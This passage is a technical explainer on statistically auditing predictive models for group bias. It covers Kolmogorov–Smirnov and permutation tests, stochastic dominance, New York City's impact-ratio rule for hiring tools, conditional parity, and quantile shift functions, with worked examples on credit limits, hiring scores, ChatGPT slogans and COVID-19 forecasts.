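Ignoring the pairs can hide a consistent bias. Suppose scores vary widely between applications, and the man's version of each one scores slightly higher. The two CDFs would almost overlap, and with a D of 0.04, the KS p-value would be practically 1. Yet if the name made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour either sex, and the chance of all 50 favouring the same sex would be about two in a quadrillion. The auditor should therefore analyse the difference within each pair, or shuffle the two names within pairs instead of across the whole file.

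Huang and Hooker found a similar effect in a different test. To check whether insurers' risk measure was acting as a stand-in for race, they estimated its effect on price twice from the same premiums, with and without a variable for minority zip codes. The change was not significant for any of the 34 insurers when they treated the two estimates as independent. Allowing for the correlation between the estimates reduced the standard error by 92% on average and made the change significant for all 34. For 16 insurers, the change also exceeded the 10% minimum they had set for a meaningful change.

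### A KS audit of marketing slogans

Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025), in *Towards Equitable AI*, used KS tests to look for bias in text from ChatGPT. They asked it for slogans for a savings product and changed only the target customer, for example to "a female individual" or to people who earn more than $250,000 a year. They collected 1,700 slogans, about 100 for each of 16 target groups and 100 for the baseline, "any individual". They then counted words from four lists, on empowerment, finance, product benefits and personalisation, and compared each group's counts with the baseline.

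With 100 slogans in each group, D must exceed 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level. A short slogan can contain only a few of the listed words, so most counts are probably 0, 1 or 2, and the ties would make the standard p-values too large. But comparing 16 groups on four word lists takes 64 tests, which would produce about three false positives at the 5% level if the p-values were accurate and no group differed from the baseline. Yilmaz and Ashqar report neither D nor p-values in their text, so readers can't judge how these problems affected the results.

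All the slogans for a group also came from one prompt. More slogans would give a more precise picture of how ChatGPT responds to that prompt, but not to other phrasings of it. Because the prompts asked for slogans aimed at particular customers, a user would expect some difference in the slogans' wording, so a rejection would not show that the difference was unfair.

To describe the bias, Yilmaz and Ashqar needed two things beyond the test: a "relative bias" percentage, based on how often each group's slogans used the listed words, and plots of the CDFs. The two often point in opposite directions:

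| Words | Groups compared | Higher by percentage | Higher according to the CDF discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Women and men | Women (14.0% v 3.5%) | Women |
| Finance | Women and men | Women (5.71% v 1.43%) | Men |
| Benefits | Women and men | Women (5.92% v 1.48%) | Men |
| Benefits | Ages 18–25 and 40+ | 18–25 (10.5% v 4.2%) | 40+ |
| Finance | Lowest and highest earners | Lowest (7.68% v 1.28%) | Highest |

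Yilmaz and Ashqar may have misread some of the curves, since a higher CDF means that more slogans have low counts. But the percentages look doubtful too. For all four word lists, the women's figure is about four times the men's, and the figures for the three income groups are in the ratio 6:3:1. By the paper's formula, these ratios should match the ratios of the raw word counts, which would be very unlikely to agree so closely across four separate lists.

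The KS test can't resolve the contradiction, because its p-value would be the same whichever group had more financial words. The average number of financial words per slogan for women and for men, with a confidence interval for the difference, would have shown which group had more.

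## Which group is disadvantaged?

An auditor can't tell from the test alone which group is worse off. The auditor also needs to know whether a high output helps or harms the person who gets it, how the model's user turns outputs into decisions, and which people can fairly be compared.

The same output can help people in one use and harm them in another. A high predicted health risk helps patients when it gets them intensive monitoring, as in Le Nhat and colleagues' hospital example, and harms them when an insurer charges them more because of it. Some outputs help only up to a point. Customers usually welcome a larger credit limit, but Model B in the first section gave every woman a limit she couldn't repay.

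Regression outputs also feed into decisions in different ways. A lender may approve everyone above a fixed score, an employer may interview the 20 highest-scoring candidates, and a card issuer may use the output itself as the credit limit. Filippi and colleagues consider several such rules for hiring scores and conclude that the right one for an audit depends on the context.

### Signed gaps and stochastic dominance

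Suppose for now that high outputs help and that the user applies one cut-off to everyone. F_A(x) − F_B(x) is then group B's lead in pass rates at cut-off x, and an auditor can record each group's largest lead separately:

D⁺ = sup (F_A(x) − F_B(x)), the largest lead for B

D⁻ = sup (F_B(x) − F_A(x)), the largest lead for A

The KS distance D is the larger of D⁺ and D⁻. For the ten applicants in the second section, D⁺ is 0.4, and D⁻ is 0 because group A never has the higher pass rate.

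When D⁻ is 0, B's outputs stochastically dominate A's, which means that the share of B above any cut-off is at least as large as the share of A. B's output is therefore at least as high at every percentile, so its median and mean are at least as high too. B's average benefit is also at least as high as A's, provided that benefit never falls as the output rises. With credit limits, for example, this holds even if an extra $1,000 matters more to someone with a small limit than to someone with a large one.

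Another measure of direction is the probability that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other, with a tie counting as half:

P(B outscores A) = P(X_B > X_A) + ½P(X_B = X_A)

The ten applicants form 25 pairs with one member from each group, and B's member has the higher score in 19 of them, or 76%. If B dominates A, this figure is at least 50%. The reverse doesn't hold, since B's member can have the higher score in most pairs even if a smaller share of B than of A scores above some cut-offs.

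These measures separate three groups from the fourth section that all had a D of 0.20 from the reference group:

| Group | Its largest lead | Reference group's largest lead | Chance of outscoring the reference group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted up | 20 points | 0 | 64% |
| Shifted down | 0 | 20 points | 36% |
| Much wider | 20 points | 20 points | 50% |

The group with the much wider spread of scores has a 50% outscoring probability, the same as if the two groups were identical, so an auditor who reported only this probability would miss the difference in spread.

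With three or more groups, the probabilities that one group outscores another can also form a cycle. Suppose group A's scores are 20, 40 and 90, group B's are 10, 60 and 80, and group C's are 30, 50 and 70. A outscores B, B outscores C, and C outscores A, each in five of nine pairs. All three groups average 50, and no group comes last. Stochastic dominance can't produce a cycle, but it often fails to rank the groups at all.

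Dominance is also hard to establish from a sample because it must hold at every cut-off. Suppose an audit of 500 people in each group finds a D⁺ of 0.20 and a D⁻ of 0.01. This is overwhelming evidence that B leads at some cut-off, but under the confidence bands from the previous section, A's true lead at another cut-off could still be as large as 14 percentage points.

### When the curves cross

Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and standard deviations of 6 in group A and 14 in group B. This is one of the cases that Filippi and colleagues use to test measures of bias.

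| Cut-off | A's pass rate | B's pass rate | Lower rate as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| 40 | 95% | 76% | 80% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 60 | 5% | 24% | 20% |
| 70 | 0.04% | 8% | Under 1% |

Group A has a larger share of its members above any cut-off below 50, while group B does at cut-offs above 50. D⁺ and D⁻ are both 0.19, the means and medians are equal, and a random member of either group outscores a random member of the other half the time. We therefore can't tell which group is disadvantaged without knowing how the scores are used. If an employer hires the top tenth of candidates and the groups are the same size, about 91% of the places go to group B. If it rejects only the bottom tenth, about 91% of those rejected also come from group B.

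The distributions of men's and women's real credit limits may also cross. In Blascak and Tranfaglia's estimates by decile, women have slightly higher limits up to the median, and men have higher limits above it. The gap in men's favor is larger and probably matters more in practice, but an auditor who checked only customers with small limits would conclude that men are the disadvantaged group.

In the table, the gap is 19 points at both 40 and 60, but only the cut-off of 40 satisfies the four-fifths rule. Even at 40, the result depends on which ratio the auditor uses, because that cut-off rejects 24% of group B and 5% of group A, making B's members nearly five times as likely to fail. Disparities look worst in ratios of pass rates when few people pass, and in ratios of rejection rates when few people fail.

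### New York City's rule for hiring scores

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. When the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the rules for the law, it first proposed dividing each group's mean score by the highest group mean.

The ratio of group means depends on where the scale starts. In the third section's example, risk scores averaged 600 in the first group and 650 in the second, with a standard deviation of 100 in each. The ratio of the means is 0.92, which is above four-fifths. Subtracting 300 points from every score would lower it to 0.86 without changing anyone's rank. If the groups are the same size, the overall median is 625, and 40% of the first group and 60% of the second score above it. The ratio of those shares is 0.67, well below four-fifths.

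DCWP switched to the median in December 2022. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's "scoring rate" as the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. Auditors must calculate these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's page for the rule, lists this version as adopted from 5 July 2023 and shows no later amendment.

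The median ratio can miss a clear case of dominance. In another of Filippi and colleagues' examples, half of each group's scores cluster around 30. The other half cluster around 70 in group A and around 80 in group B. If the upper clusters have a standard deviation of 4, a cut-off of 75 passes 5% of A and 45% of B, and no cut-off passes a larger share of A than of B. But about half of each group scores above the overall median, so the median ratio is close to 1. Holistic AI, the London AI auditing company where Filippi and colleagues work, warned the city in January 2023 that the metric could be misleading for distributions with two peaks, but DCWP kept the median.

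Ties create a different problem, because the final rule counts scores above the median, while Filippi and colleagues' formula counts scores at or above it. Suppose a tool sorts candidates from two equally large groups into three tiers:

| Tier | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10% | 20% |
| Middle | 80% | 50% |
| Bottom | 10% | 30% |

The median candidate is in the middle tier, so the result depends on whether that tier is counted. Counting only people above the median gives 10% of A and 20% of B, so A has the lower rate, with an impact ratio of 0.50. Counting people at or above the median gives 90% of A and 70% of B, so B has the lower rate, with a ratio of 0.78.

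Small groups can also distort the ratios. The rule's worked example covers 168 applicants whom a tool has scored for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. Hispanic men (12 of 16 above the median) and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men (3 of 4) share the highest scoring rate, 75%. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4%. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, his group's rate would have been 100%, and the impact ratio of every other combination would have fallen by about a quarter.

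The rule sets no pass mark. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ, explains that the law doesn't require employers to take any specific action based on the results, though other discrimination laws still apply. It also describes the required calculations as a minimum, so auditors can add better ones.

Employers have had little reason to do more than the minimum. New York's State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). That may be changing, as the law firm WilmerHale expects DCWP to enforce more aggressively across its work. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

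### A ratio for every cut-off

Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the impact ratio at every cut-off instead of only at the median. If an employer rejects a proportion p of all candidates, let Q(p) be the score that separates those it rejects from the rest. The ratio for group i is

R_i(p) = P(score ≥ Q(p) | group i) / (the highest such share in any group)

Plotting R_i(p) for every p from 0 to 1 gives a curve for each group, and the point at p = 0.5 is the median ratio. Identical distributions give a flat line at 1. Filippi and colleagues then reduce the curve to two numbers:

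AucDI_i = ∫ R_i(p) π(p) dp

PfDI_i = ∫ 1[R_i(p) ≥ 0.8] π(p) dp

The weight π(p) represents how likely the employer is to reject a proportion p of candidates. AucDI is the average ratio over all rejection rates, and PfDI is the share of rejection rates at which the group satisfies the four-fifths rule. Filippi and colleagues weight all rejection rates equally in their calculations, but note that better information about p would improve both measures.

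Here are the results for the two normal distributions with a mean of 50, assuming groups of equal size:

| Measure | A (standard deviation 6) | B (standard deviation 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AucDI | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| PfDI | 0.61 | 0.87 |

AucDI and PfDI detect a disparity that the city's measures miss. With a threshold of 0.8, however, both flag only group A as disadvantaged, even though A is ahead at half of all rejection rates. This happens because they use ratios of pass rates, which fall furthest when few people pass. For an employer that rejects only one candidate in ten, the weight π(p) should be concentrated near p = 0.1, where group B is behind. Weighting all rejection rates equally is a choice about which decisions matter, and here it determines which group looks disadvantaged.

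Filippi and colleagues also tried the measures on the recruitment company's 77,460 candidates from the fourth section. The company turned each score into a yes or no at 50, so the analysis could compare the median ratio with the ratio at the cut-off in actual use. With ten models and two characteristics (sex and ethnicity), there were 20 cases to check. In four of them, the two ratios fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for at least one group. All four concerned ethnicity, and in three the median ratio missed a disparity at the company's cut-off. These are the figures for predictor 3:

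| Measure | Asian | Black | Hispanic/Latino | Two or more ethnicities | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Median ratio | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Ratio at a score of 50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| AucDI | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| PfDI | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Black candidates have the lowest value on every measure and satisfy the four-fifths rule at only a third of rejection rates, so the choice of cut-off hardly affects the conclusion about them. The cut-off does matter for candidates with two or more ethnicities, whose ratio is 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the company's cut-off. This disparity doesn't show in AucDI either, because AucDI averages over many cut-offs that the company never used. Filippi and colleagues accept that when the threshold is known, an auditor should compare pass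 rates at that threshold.

The median ratio's three misses in 20 overstate the case against it. For predictor 1, the ratio for Black candidates was 0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the cut-off, a very small difference. Of the three misses, only those for predictors 3 and 5 involved a substantial difference, about 0.10 each. For predictor 2, the median ratio made the opposite error, flagging Asian candidates at 0.799 when their ratio at the company's cut-off was 0.91. The mean ratio did worst, never falling below 0.84 in the four cases, so DCWP's first proposal would have flagged nobody.

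### Parity only in the tail

When a model's user acts only on high scores, the auditor can compare the groups on those scores alone. At every cut-off above 50, a larger share of group B than of group A passes, so this comparison gives a clear answer. The range below 50 would give the opposite answer, so the auditor has to choose the range before looking at the curves, based on how the user makes decisions.

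Le Nhat and colleagues (2026) turn this restriction into a fairness criterion. For a threshold α and a proportion p, it requires every group to have

- the same CDF at every value from α upwards, and
- exactly a proportion p of its outputs at or below α.

Below α, the groups may differ in any way. Their method adjusts the predictions of an existing model while changing them as little as possible, as measured by squared differences. It first finds each person's rank within their own group. People ranked at or below p keep their prediction, unless it exceeds α, in which case the method lowers it to α. Everyone ranked above p gets the average of the groups' predictions at that rank, weighted by group size. (If that average is below α, the method uses a value just above α instead.)

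Take the same two groups, again of equal size, with α = 60 and p = 0.9:

| Rank within group | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 42 | 42 | 32 | 32 |
| 50th percentile | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80th percentile | 55 | 55 | 62 | 60 |
| 95th percentile | 60 | 66 | 73 | 66 |
| 99th percentile | 64 | 73 | 83 | 73 |

The adjustment changes the share of predictions above 60 from 5% in group A and 24% in group B to 10% in both. With a cut-off of 40, 95% of group A and 76% of group B still pass, so this tail adjustment would not help an employer that rejects only the weakest candidates. But it reduces accuracy less than full statistical parity would. If the original predictions were the best possible, it would add about 6.4 to the mean squared error, compared with 16 for full parity.

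In 2025, He and colleagues proposed a related criterion that enforces parity over chosen ranges of ranks during training. Le Nhat and colleagues' method works on a finished model and needs no true outcomes for the adjustment, but it needs each person's group at prediction time. This rules out some applications, such as employment tests in the US, where the law has prohibited employers from adjusting scores by race or sex since 1991.

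Weighting by group size also affects which group's predictions change more. Under full statistical parity with groups of 90% and 10%, the majority's predictions move by a tenth of the gap between the groups at each rank and the minority's by nine-tenths, so the minority's mean squared distance from the best prediction is 81 times the majority's. Comparing the groups' outputs would not reveal this imbalance. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) shows that it is avoidable by constructing a model that satisfies statistical parity and has the same mean squared distance from the best prediction in both groups, without giving everyone the same output.

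### Compared with whom?

Suppose a lender gives every high earner a limit of $10,000 and every low earner $4,000, whatever their group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High earners | 70% | 30% |
| Low earners | 30% | 70% |
| Average limit | $8,200 | $5,800 |

The two groups' CDFs differ most at $4,000, where the CDF is 0.3 for group A and 0.7 for group B, so D is 0.4. Group A's outputs dominate group B's, which is the clearest evidence of direction that outputs alone can give. Yet D is zero among both high earners and low earners. Group B is therefore worse off if the auditor compares everyone, but neither group is if the auditor compares people with the same income.

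Conditional parity requires equal distributions within each level of some chosen feature, such as income. In symbols, for every level l at which both groups appear,

P(f(X) ≤ z | A = a, L = l) is the same for every group a and every cut-off z

where L is the chosen feature. New York's investigation of Apple Card made a comparison of this kind when it looked at women and men with equivalent credit characteristics.

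Controlling for income can also reveal a disparity that the overall figures hide. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, give this example of loan approvals:

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
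| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Men's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher than women's at every income level, but the overall rates match because far more of the women have high incomes. If applicants with the same income are equally qualified, the lender is treating women worse, and a test of statistical parity would not detect it.

A lender usually can't satisfy both criteria. In the example with two income levels, let G_H and G_L be the CDFs of limits for high and low earners. Under conditional parity these are the same in both groups, so group A's overall CDF is 0.7G_H + 0.3G_L and group B's is 0.3G_H + 0.7G_L. These differ by 0.4|G_H − G_L|, which is zero everywhere only if high and low earners have the same distribution of limits, so the lender would have to ignore income to satisfy both.

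### Many strata, few people

Matching people on income alone is rarely enough, because a lender would also want to compare people with similar debts and payment histories. Each added feature divides the sample further. Suppose an auditor has 500 women and 500 men and sorts them into 20 income bands and five credit-score bands. That makes 100 strata, with an average of five women and five men in each.

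With five people from each group in a stratum, the p-value of a KS test can't fall below about 0.008. Holm's first threshold for 100 tests is 0.0005, so the auditor could never reject equality in any stratum. Averaging D across the strata doesn't work on its own either, because chance alone makes D so large in groups of five that a model with perfect conditional parity would appear severely biased.

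The auditor can pool the evidence across strata by comparing the average D with the averages obtained after shuffling group labels within each stratum. Averaging the signed gap instead of D also preserves the direction of the difference, but opposite gaps in different strata can cancel out.

Wider bands each contain more people, but those people are less alike. Suppose every customer's limit is exactly 10% of income. In a band from $50,000 to $100,000, women might average $60,000 and men $80,000, which gives average limits of $6,000 and $8,000. The auditor would find a $2,000 gap within the band, even though women and men with the same income have the same limit.

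Developers face a similar trade-off. Ghassemi and colleagues note that a model restricted to the chosen features satisfies conditional parity automatically but may predict badly, while training a separate model for each stratum requires enough data in each. They instead train one model on all the data and penalise differences between the groups' output distributions within strata.

To combine the strata into one figure, someone also has to decide how much each should count. Ghassemi and colleagues discuss three weightings. Suppose a loan audit has the applicant shares in the table above and three times as many men as women, and that the approval gap is 30 points among high earners and zero elsewhere:

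| Weight given to each income level | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10 points |
| Its share of all applicants | 6.75 points |
| The average of its shares of men and of women | 10.5 points |

Weighting by all applicants gives the smallest figure because high earners are rare among men, who are the majority. The third option avoids favouring the larger group and seems the best default for an audit. A single figure still can't show that the whole gap lies among high earners, so an auditor should also publish the results for each level.

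### Which variables are legitimate?

Ghassemi and colleagues call the features that an auditor holds constant "legitimate" and let the user choose them. That choice can determine whether a model passes. If the auditor holds nothing constant, conditional parity is the same as statistical parity. If the auditor holds every input constant and group membership is not an input, any deterministic model will pass, because people with identical inputs get the same output whatever their group. A lender could then use postcodes as a stand-in for race and still pass.

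Income is a hard case. It affects how much a customer can repay, so a lender has good reason to consider it, and the lender didn't cause the pay gap between women and men. But if some of that gap comes from discrimination by employers, comparing women only with men on the same income means accepting the effects of that discrimination. The overall comparison measures how far the lender's limits pass an existing disadvantage on to women, while the comparison at equal incomes measures whether the lender adds to it. Both are useful, and they support different remedies.

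A commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objects that auditing a hiring tool only by impact ratios equates bias with differences in scores, and argues that the auditor must also consider whether the scores are valid. The criticism is fair, because under the city's rule a test that accurately measured an essential job skill could show the same impact ratio as an arbitrary one. But a variable isn't legitimate just because it predicts the outcome. A postcode, for example, may help predict loan repayment partly because it reflects race.

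Variables that the lender itself assigns are easier to rule out as controls. Suppose a bank places customers in a "gold" or "basic" tier and sets limits by tier. Controlling for tier would make the gap between men and women disappear even if the bank had assigned the tiers by sex, so the auditor would be using the bank's own decision to excuse the gap.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes a benchmark that doesn't require choosing which variables are legitimate. It compares feature attributions, the amount each input adds to or subtracts from a person's prediction, and requires their distribution to be the same in every group. Suppose women's incomes lower their credit limits by $1,000 on average and their payment histories raise them by $1,000. Their average limit might match men's, but the attributions would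 differ.

This "equal treatment" criterion is stricter than statistical parity. When the attributions add up to the prediction minus a constant, as Shapley values do, groups with the same joint distribution of attributions must have the same distribution of predictions. The lender with limits of $10,000 and $4,000 would therefore fail the criterion, despite treating equal earners equally. To test the criterion, Mougan Navarro trains a classifier to identify people's groups from their attributions and measures its AUC, the probability that it gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. An AUC well above 0.5 shows that the groups' attributions differ, but not which group benefits.

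An auditor cannot calculate which variables legitimately justify a gap between groups, so the auditor should report the gap for everyone, at equal incomes, and at equal incomes and credit histories. A regulator who rejects income as a justification can then use the gap for everyone, while a lender who defends it can use the gap at equal incomes.

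## How do the distributions differ in centre, spread and shape?

After a distribution test rejects equality, the auditor still has to describe how the distributions differ. To do this, Gursoy and Kakadiaris follow the Anderson–Darling test with pairwise comparisons of the errors' mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis.

Each comparison is a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels as in earlier sections. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce an absolute difference, for example in variance, at least as large as the observed one.

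Gursoy and Kakadiaris chose shuffling because the standard tests make assumptions that an auditor can't rely on after rejecting equal distributions. One-way analysis of variance, the usual test for equal means, assumes normal distributions with equal variances, and its common alternative, the Kruskal–Wallis test, assumes distributions of the same shape. For equal skewness and equal kurtosis, they knew of no existing test. Shuffling handles all four moments in the same way, although strictly it assumes that the groups are interchangeable in every respect, not only in the moment under test. Li and colleagues object that permutation tests scale poorly to large datasets, but Gursoy and Kakadiaris ran 100,000 shuffles on tens of thousands of errors.

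### What each moment means for credit limits

In the credit-limit example from the first section, if men's signed errors average above zero and women's average below it, men on average get more credit than they can repay and women get less than they could repay. Gursoy and Kakadiaris call this an advantage for men. That is usually right, though a limit that someone can't repay may not benefit them.

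If the means are equal but men's errors have the larger variance, women get more consistent limits, while some men gain from limits set too high and others lose from limits set too low. Neither sex is ahead on average. But if customers lose more from a limit $3,000 too low than they gain from one $3,000 too high, the wider spread usually leaves men worse off.

Skewness is harder to interpret. In this example, the means and variances are equal:

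| | Nine customers in ten | One customer in ten | Mean error | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | $1,000 too low | $9,000 too high | 0 | $3,000 | +2.7 |
| Women | $1,000 too high | $9,000 too low | 0 | $3,000 | −2.7 |

A few men are in a highly advantageous position at the expense of other men, as Gursoy and Kakadiaris would say, but nine men in ten also do worse than nine women in ten. Which sex the model harms depends on whether a few large losses matter more than many small ones, and we can't determine that from skewness.

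A group with higher kurtosis has more extreme errors in one or both directions. Gursoy and Kakadiaris accept that kurtosis rarely shows which group is better off, but they think a high value suggests the model has not learned well for that group. However, a model can have higher kurtosis for the group it has learned better. Suppose half of the men get $3,000 too much and half get $3,000 too little. Their errors have a standard deviation of $3,000 and a kurtosis of 1. Now suppose 99% of women get exactly the right limit, while one woman in 200 gets $30,000 too much and one in 200 gets $30,000 too little. The standard deviation is again $3,000, but the kurtosis is 100, even though the model is wrong for far fewer women than men.

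### The COVID-19 case study

Gursoy and Kakadiaris tested COVID-19 forecasts for 2021 from a federal programme that collected forecasts from more than 20 partners and combined them into an "ensemble" forecast. They kept only the five forecasts with at least 150,000 predictions, because many partners covered only some weeks or counties: the ensemble and those from Columbia University, Facebook, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the University of Virginia. They also dropped every county-week with fewer than 100 new cases.

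Non-Hispanic White people make up slightly less than 60% of the US population. Gursoy and Kakadiaris put the 2,494 counties with a higher share in one group (W) and the other 648 in a second group (N). Group N therefore includes counties where White residents are a smaller majority than they are nationally. Group W accounted for 76% of the predictions. The study used percentage errors because counties differ so much in population.

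After the Anderson–Darling test had rejected equality for all five forecasts, the follow-up compared these moments (the value for group W comes first):

| Forecast | Average absolute error, all counties | Mean error, W and N | Standard deviation, W and N | Skewness, W and N | Kurtosis, W and N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 31% | −9%, −6% | 40%, 46% | 3, 2 | 86, 25 |
| Facebook | 41% | −30%, −16% | 39%, 46% | 1, 2 | 4, 11 |
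| Johns Hopkins | 36% | 0%, 6% | 59%, 112% | 17, 31 | 940, 1,550 |
| Virginia | 35% | 0%, 3% | 55%, 66% | 6, 9 | 122, 286 |
| Ensemble | 26% | −10%, −6% | 33%, 36% | 1, 2 | 6, 13 |

At the 1% level, the difference in means was significant for every forecast, the difference in variance for every forecast except Virginia's, and the difference in skewness only for the ensemble. No difference in kurtosis was significant, even at the 5% level.

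Gursoy and Kakadiaris conclude that the forecasts underestimated the spread of COVID-19 in W counties relative to N counties. The underestimates might have led to fewer healthcare resources for W counties, or to fewer restrictions there, so it isn't clear which group was worse off. In the Johns Hopkins and Virginia forecasts, the average error in W counties was about zero, and the bias came from overestimates for N counties.

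Gursoy and Kakadiaris also conclude that forecasts were less consistent for N counties than for W counties. For the ensemble, this difference comes mostly from a few very bad predictions. The ensemble predicted more than double the actual cases in 0.99% of N predictions and 0.40% of W predictions, with average errors of 156% and 149%. Without these predictions, the published figures imply standard deviations of about 32% in N counties and 31% in W counties, instead of 36% and 33%. The ensemble also often predicted no cases for W counties, an error of −100%, and they suggest that these zeros explain a considerable part of the underprediction. A table of moments doesn't reveal such failures, which a health department would want to fix individually.

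Dropping county-weeks with fewer than 100 cases may also have created some of the difference in means. Suppose a small county's forecast is always 105 cases and the actual number varies between 80 and 130. Dropping the weeks below 100 removes only weeks when the forecast was too high, so the remaining errors make the forecast look too low. A large county that never falls below 100 cases is unaffected. Whiter counties tend to be smaller, so this selection would push their average error down further. Gursoy and Kakadiaris list the removal as a limitation, along with unreliable case counts and debatable county labels. They present the study as motivation for further work, not as conclusive evidence.

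### Why 940 and 1,550 are not significantly different

Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so a few large errors can determine it. If the Johns Hopkins forecast had 44,000 predictions, the smallest number in the study, about 10,600 of them were for N counties. Three errors of 48 standard deviations among them could produce a skewness of about 31 and a kurtosis of about 1,500. Each would mean predicting about 55 times the actual number of cases.

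When the auditor shuffles the labels, these few errors land in one group or the other by chance. Suppose three of the 44,000 errors are 5,400% and the rest are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60%. The kurtosis of each group then depends almost entirely on where the three errors land:

| Large errors in W | Large errors in N | Share of shuffles | Kurtosis of W | Kurtosis of N | Difference |
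|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 44% | 1,970 | 3 | 1,967 |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 1,780 | 1,990 | 210 |
| 1 | 2 | 13% | 1,270 | 1,930 | 660 |
| 0 | 3 | 1% | 3 | 1,710 | 1,707 |

The observed difference was 610, and more than half of these shuffles produce a larger one. An auditor who used the textbook standard error for normal data, √(24/n), would get about 0.05 for the N counties and wrongly treat the difference as overwhelming evidence.

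The same problem affects skewness to a lesser degree. The ensemble's skewness differed significantly between W counties (1) and N counties (2), but the Johns Hopkins values of 17 and 31 did not differ significantly. When a few errors are enormous, even tens of thousands of predictions may be too few to compare skewness or kurtosis, so a non-significant difference doesn't show that the tails are alike. The share of errors beyond a stated size, such as the ensemble's 0.40% and 0.99%, is much easier to estimate than kurtosis and has a plain meaning.

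### Quantile differences

Instead of summarising each group with four numbers, the auditor can compare people at the same rank, such as the median woman with the median man. Doksum (1974), in *Empirical Probability Plots and Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Models*, defined the quantile difference as a function of the first group's output x:

Δ(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)) − x

Doksum's shift function, Δ(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)) − x, is the difference between the second group's output at a given rank and the first group's output x at the same rank, where F and G are the CDFs of the first and second groups. Doksum proved that Δ is essentially the only function that turns the first group's distribution into the second's when Δ(x) is added to each output x.

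The auditor plots Δ(x) on the vertical axis against the first group's outputs on the horizontal axis. The table gives points from three such plots, each comparing a different group with a normal reference group that has a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 100. The "wider" group is also normal with the same mean, but its standard deviation is 238. The "skewed" group has the reference group's mean and standard deviation but a long right tail.

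| Percentile | Reference score | Shifted group minus reference | Wider group minus reference | Skewed group minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 472 | +50 | −177 | +39 |
| 25th | 533 | +50 | −93 | −4 |
| 50th | 600 | +50 | 0 | −31 |
| 75th | 667 | +50 | +93 | −29 |
| 90th | 728 | +50 | +177 | +2 |

A flat line means the second group's distribution is the same as the first group's but shifted up or down. A straight sloping line means the spread differs, because if the second group's outputs are distributed like a + bx, then Δ(x) = a + (b − 1)x. The line for the wider group rises by 1.38 points for every point on the reference scale. Stretching or shifting a distribution doesn't change its skewness or kurtosis, so a bend in the line means the shapes differ.

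This reading works only if the horizontal axis shows outputs. If the auditor plots the differences against percentiles, the wider group's line becomes an S-shaped curve because scores are further apart in the tails. A difference in spread then looks like a difference in shape. The auditor should also check which group the software subtracts, since some programs use the opposite sign to Doksum's.

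Rousselet, Pernet and Wilcox (2017), in *Beyond differences in means*, recommended graphical methods of this kind for comparing two groups in neuroscience. A guide by Rousselet (2020) shows what they can add to a test. In two of its simulated examples, each with 300 observations per group, a t-test finds a clear difference in means and the KS test also rejects. In one, the second group is higher by about 0.6 units at every decile. In the other, the two groups are almost equal up to the median, and the gap grows steadily above it. In a third example, the line still wobbles even though both samples come from the same normal distribution, so the auditor shouldn't interpret every small bend.

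Real credit limits resemble the example in which the gap opens above the median. In the first section's table, the gap between men's and women's limits is zero at the 25th percentile and $300 at the median. If men's limits were simply a stretched version of women's, those two values would imply a gap of about $800 at the 75th percentile, but the gap there is $1,400.

The plot doesn't show why the gap exists, but regression can help explain it. Blascak and Tranfaglia attribute only 10% of the average gap in credit limits to differences in men's and women's observed characteristics, although men reported much higher incomes. They attribute 87% to differences in how those characteristics relate to credit limits for men and for women.

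### Confidence bands from the KS test

Doksum and Sievers, in *Plotting with confidence*, use the critical value of the KS test, c, to build a confidence band for the whole plot. For each output x in the first group, the auditor finds its rank F(x) and the second group's outputs at ranks F(x) − c and F(x) + c. Subtracting x from these two outputs gives the lower and upper limits for Δ(x). With 95% confidence, the true Δ(x) lies inside the band at every x.

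With 500 people in each group, c is 0.086. If the samples matched the true distributions of the reference and shifted groups, the band for the 50-point shift would run from +28 to +72 at the median and from +11 to +142 at the 90th percentile. Above about the 91st percentile, the band would have no upper limit because F(x) + c exceeds 1.

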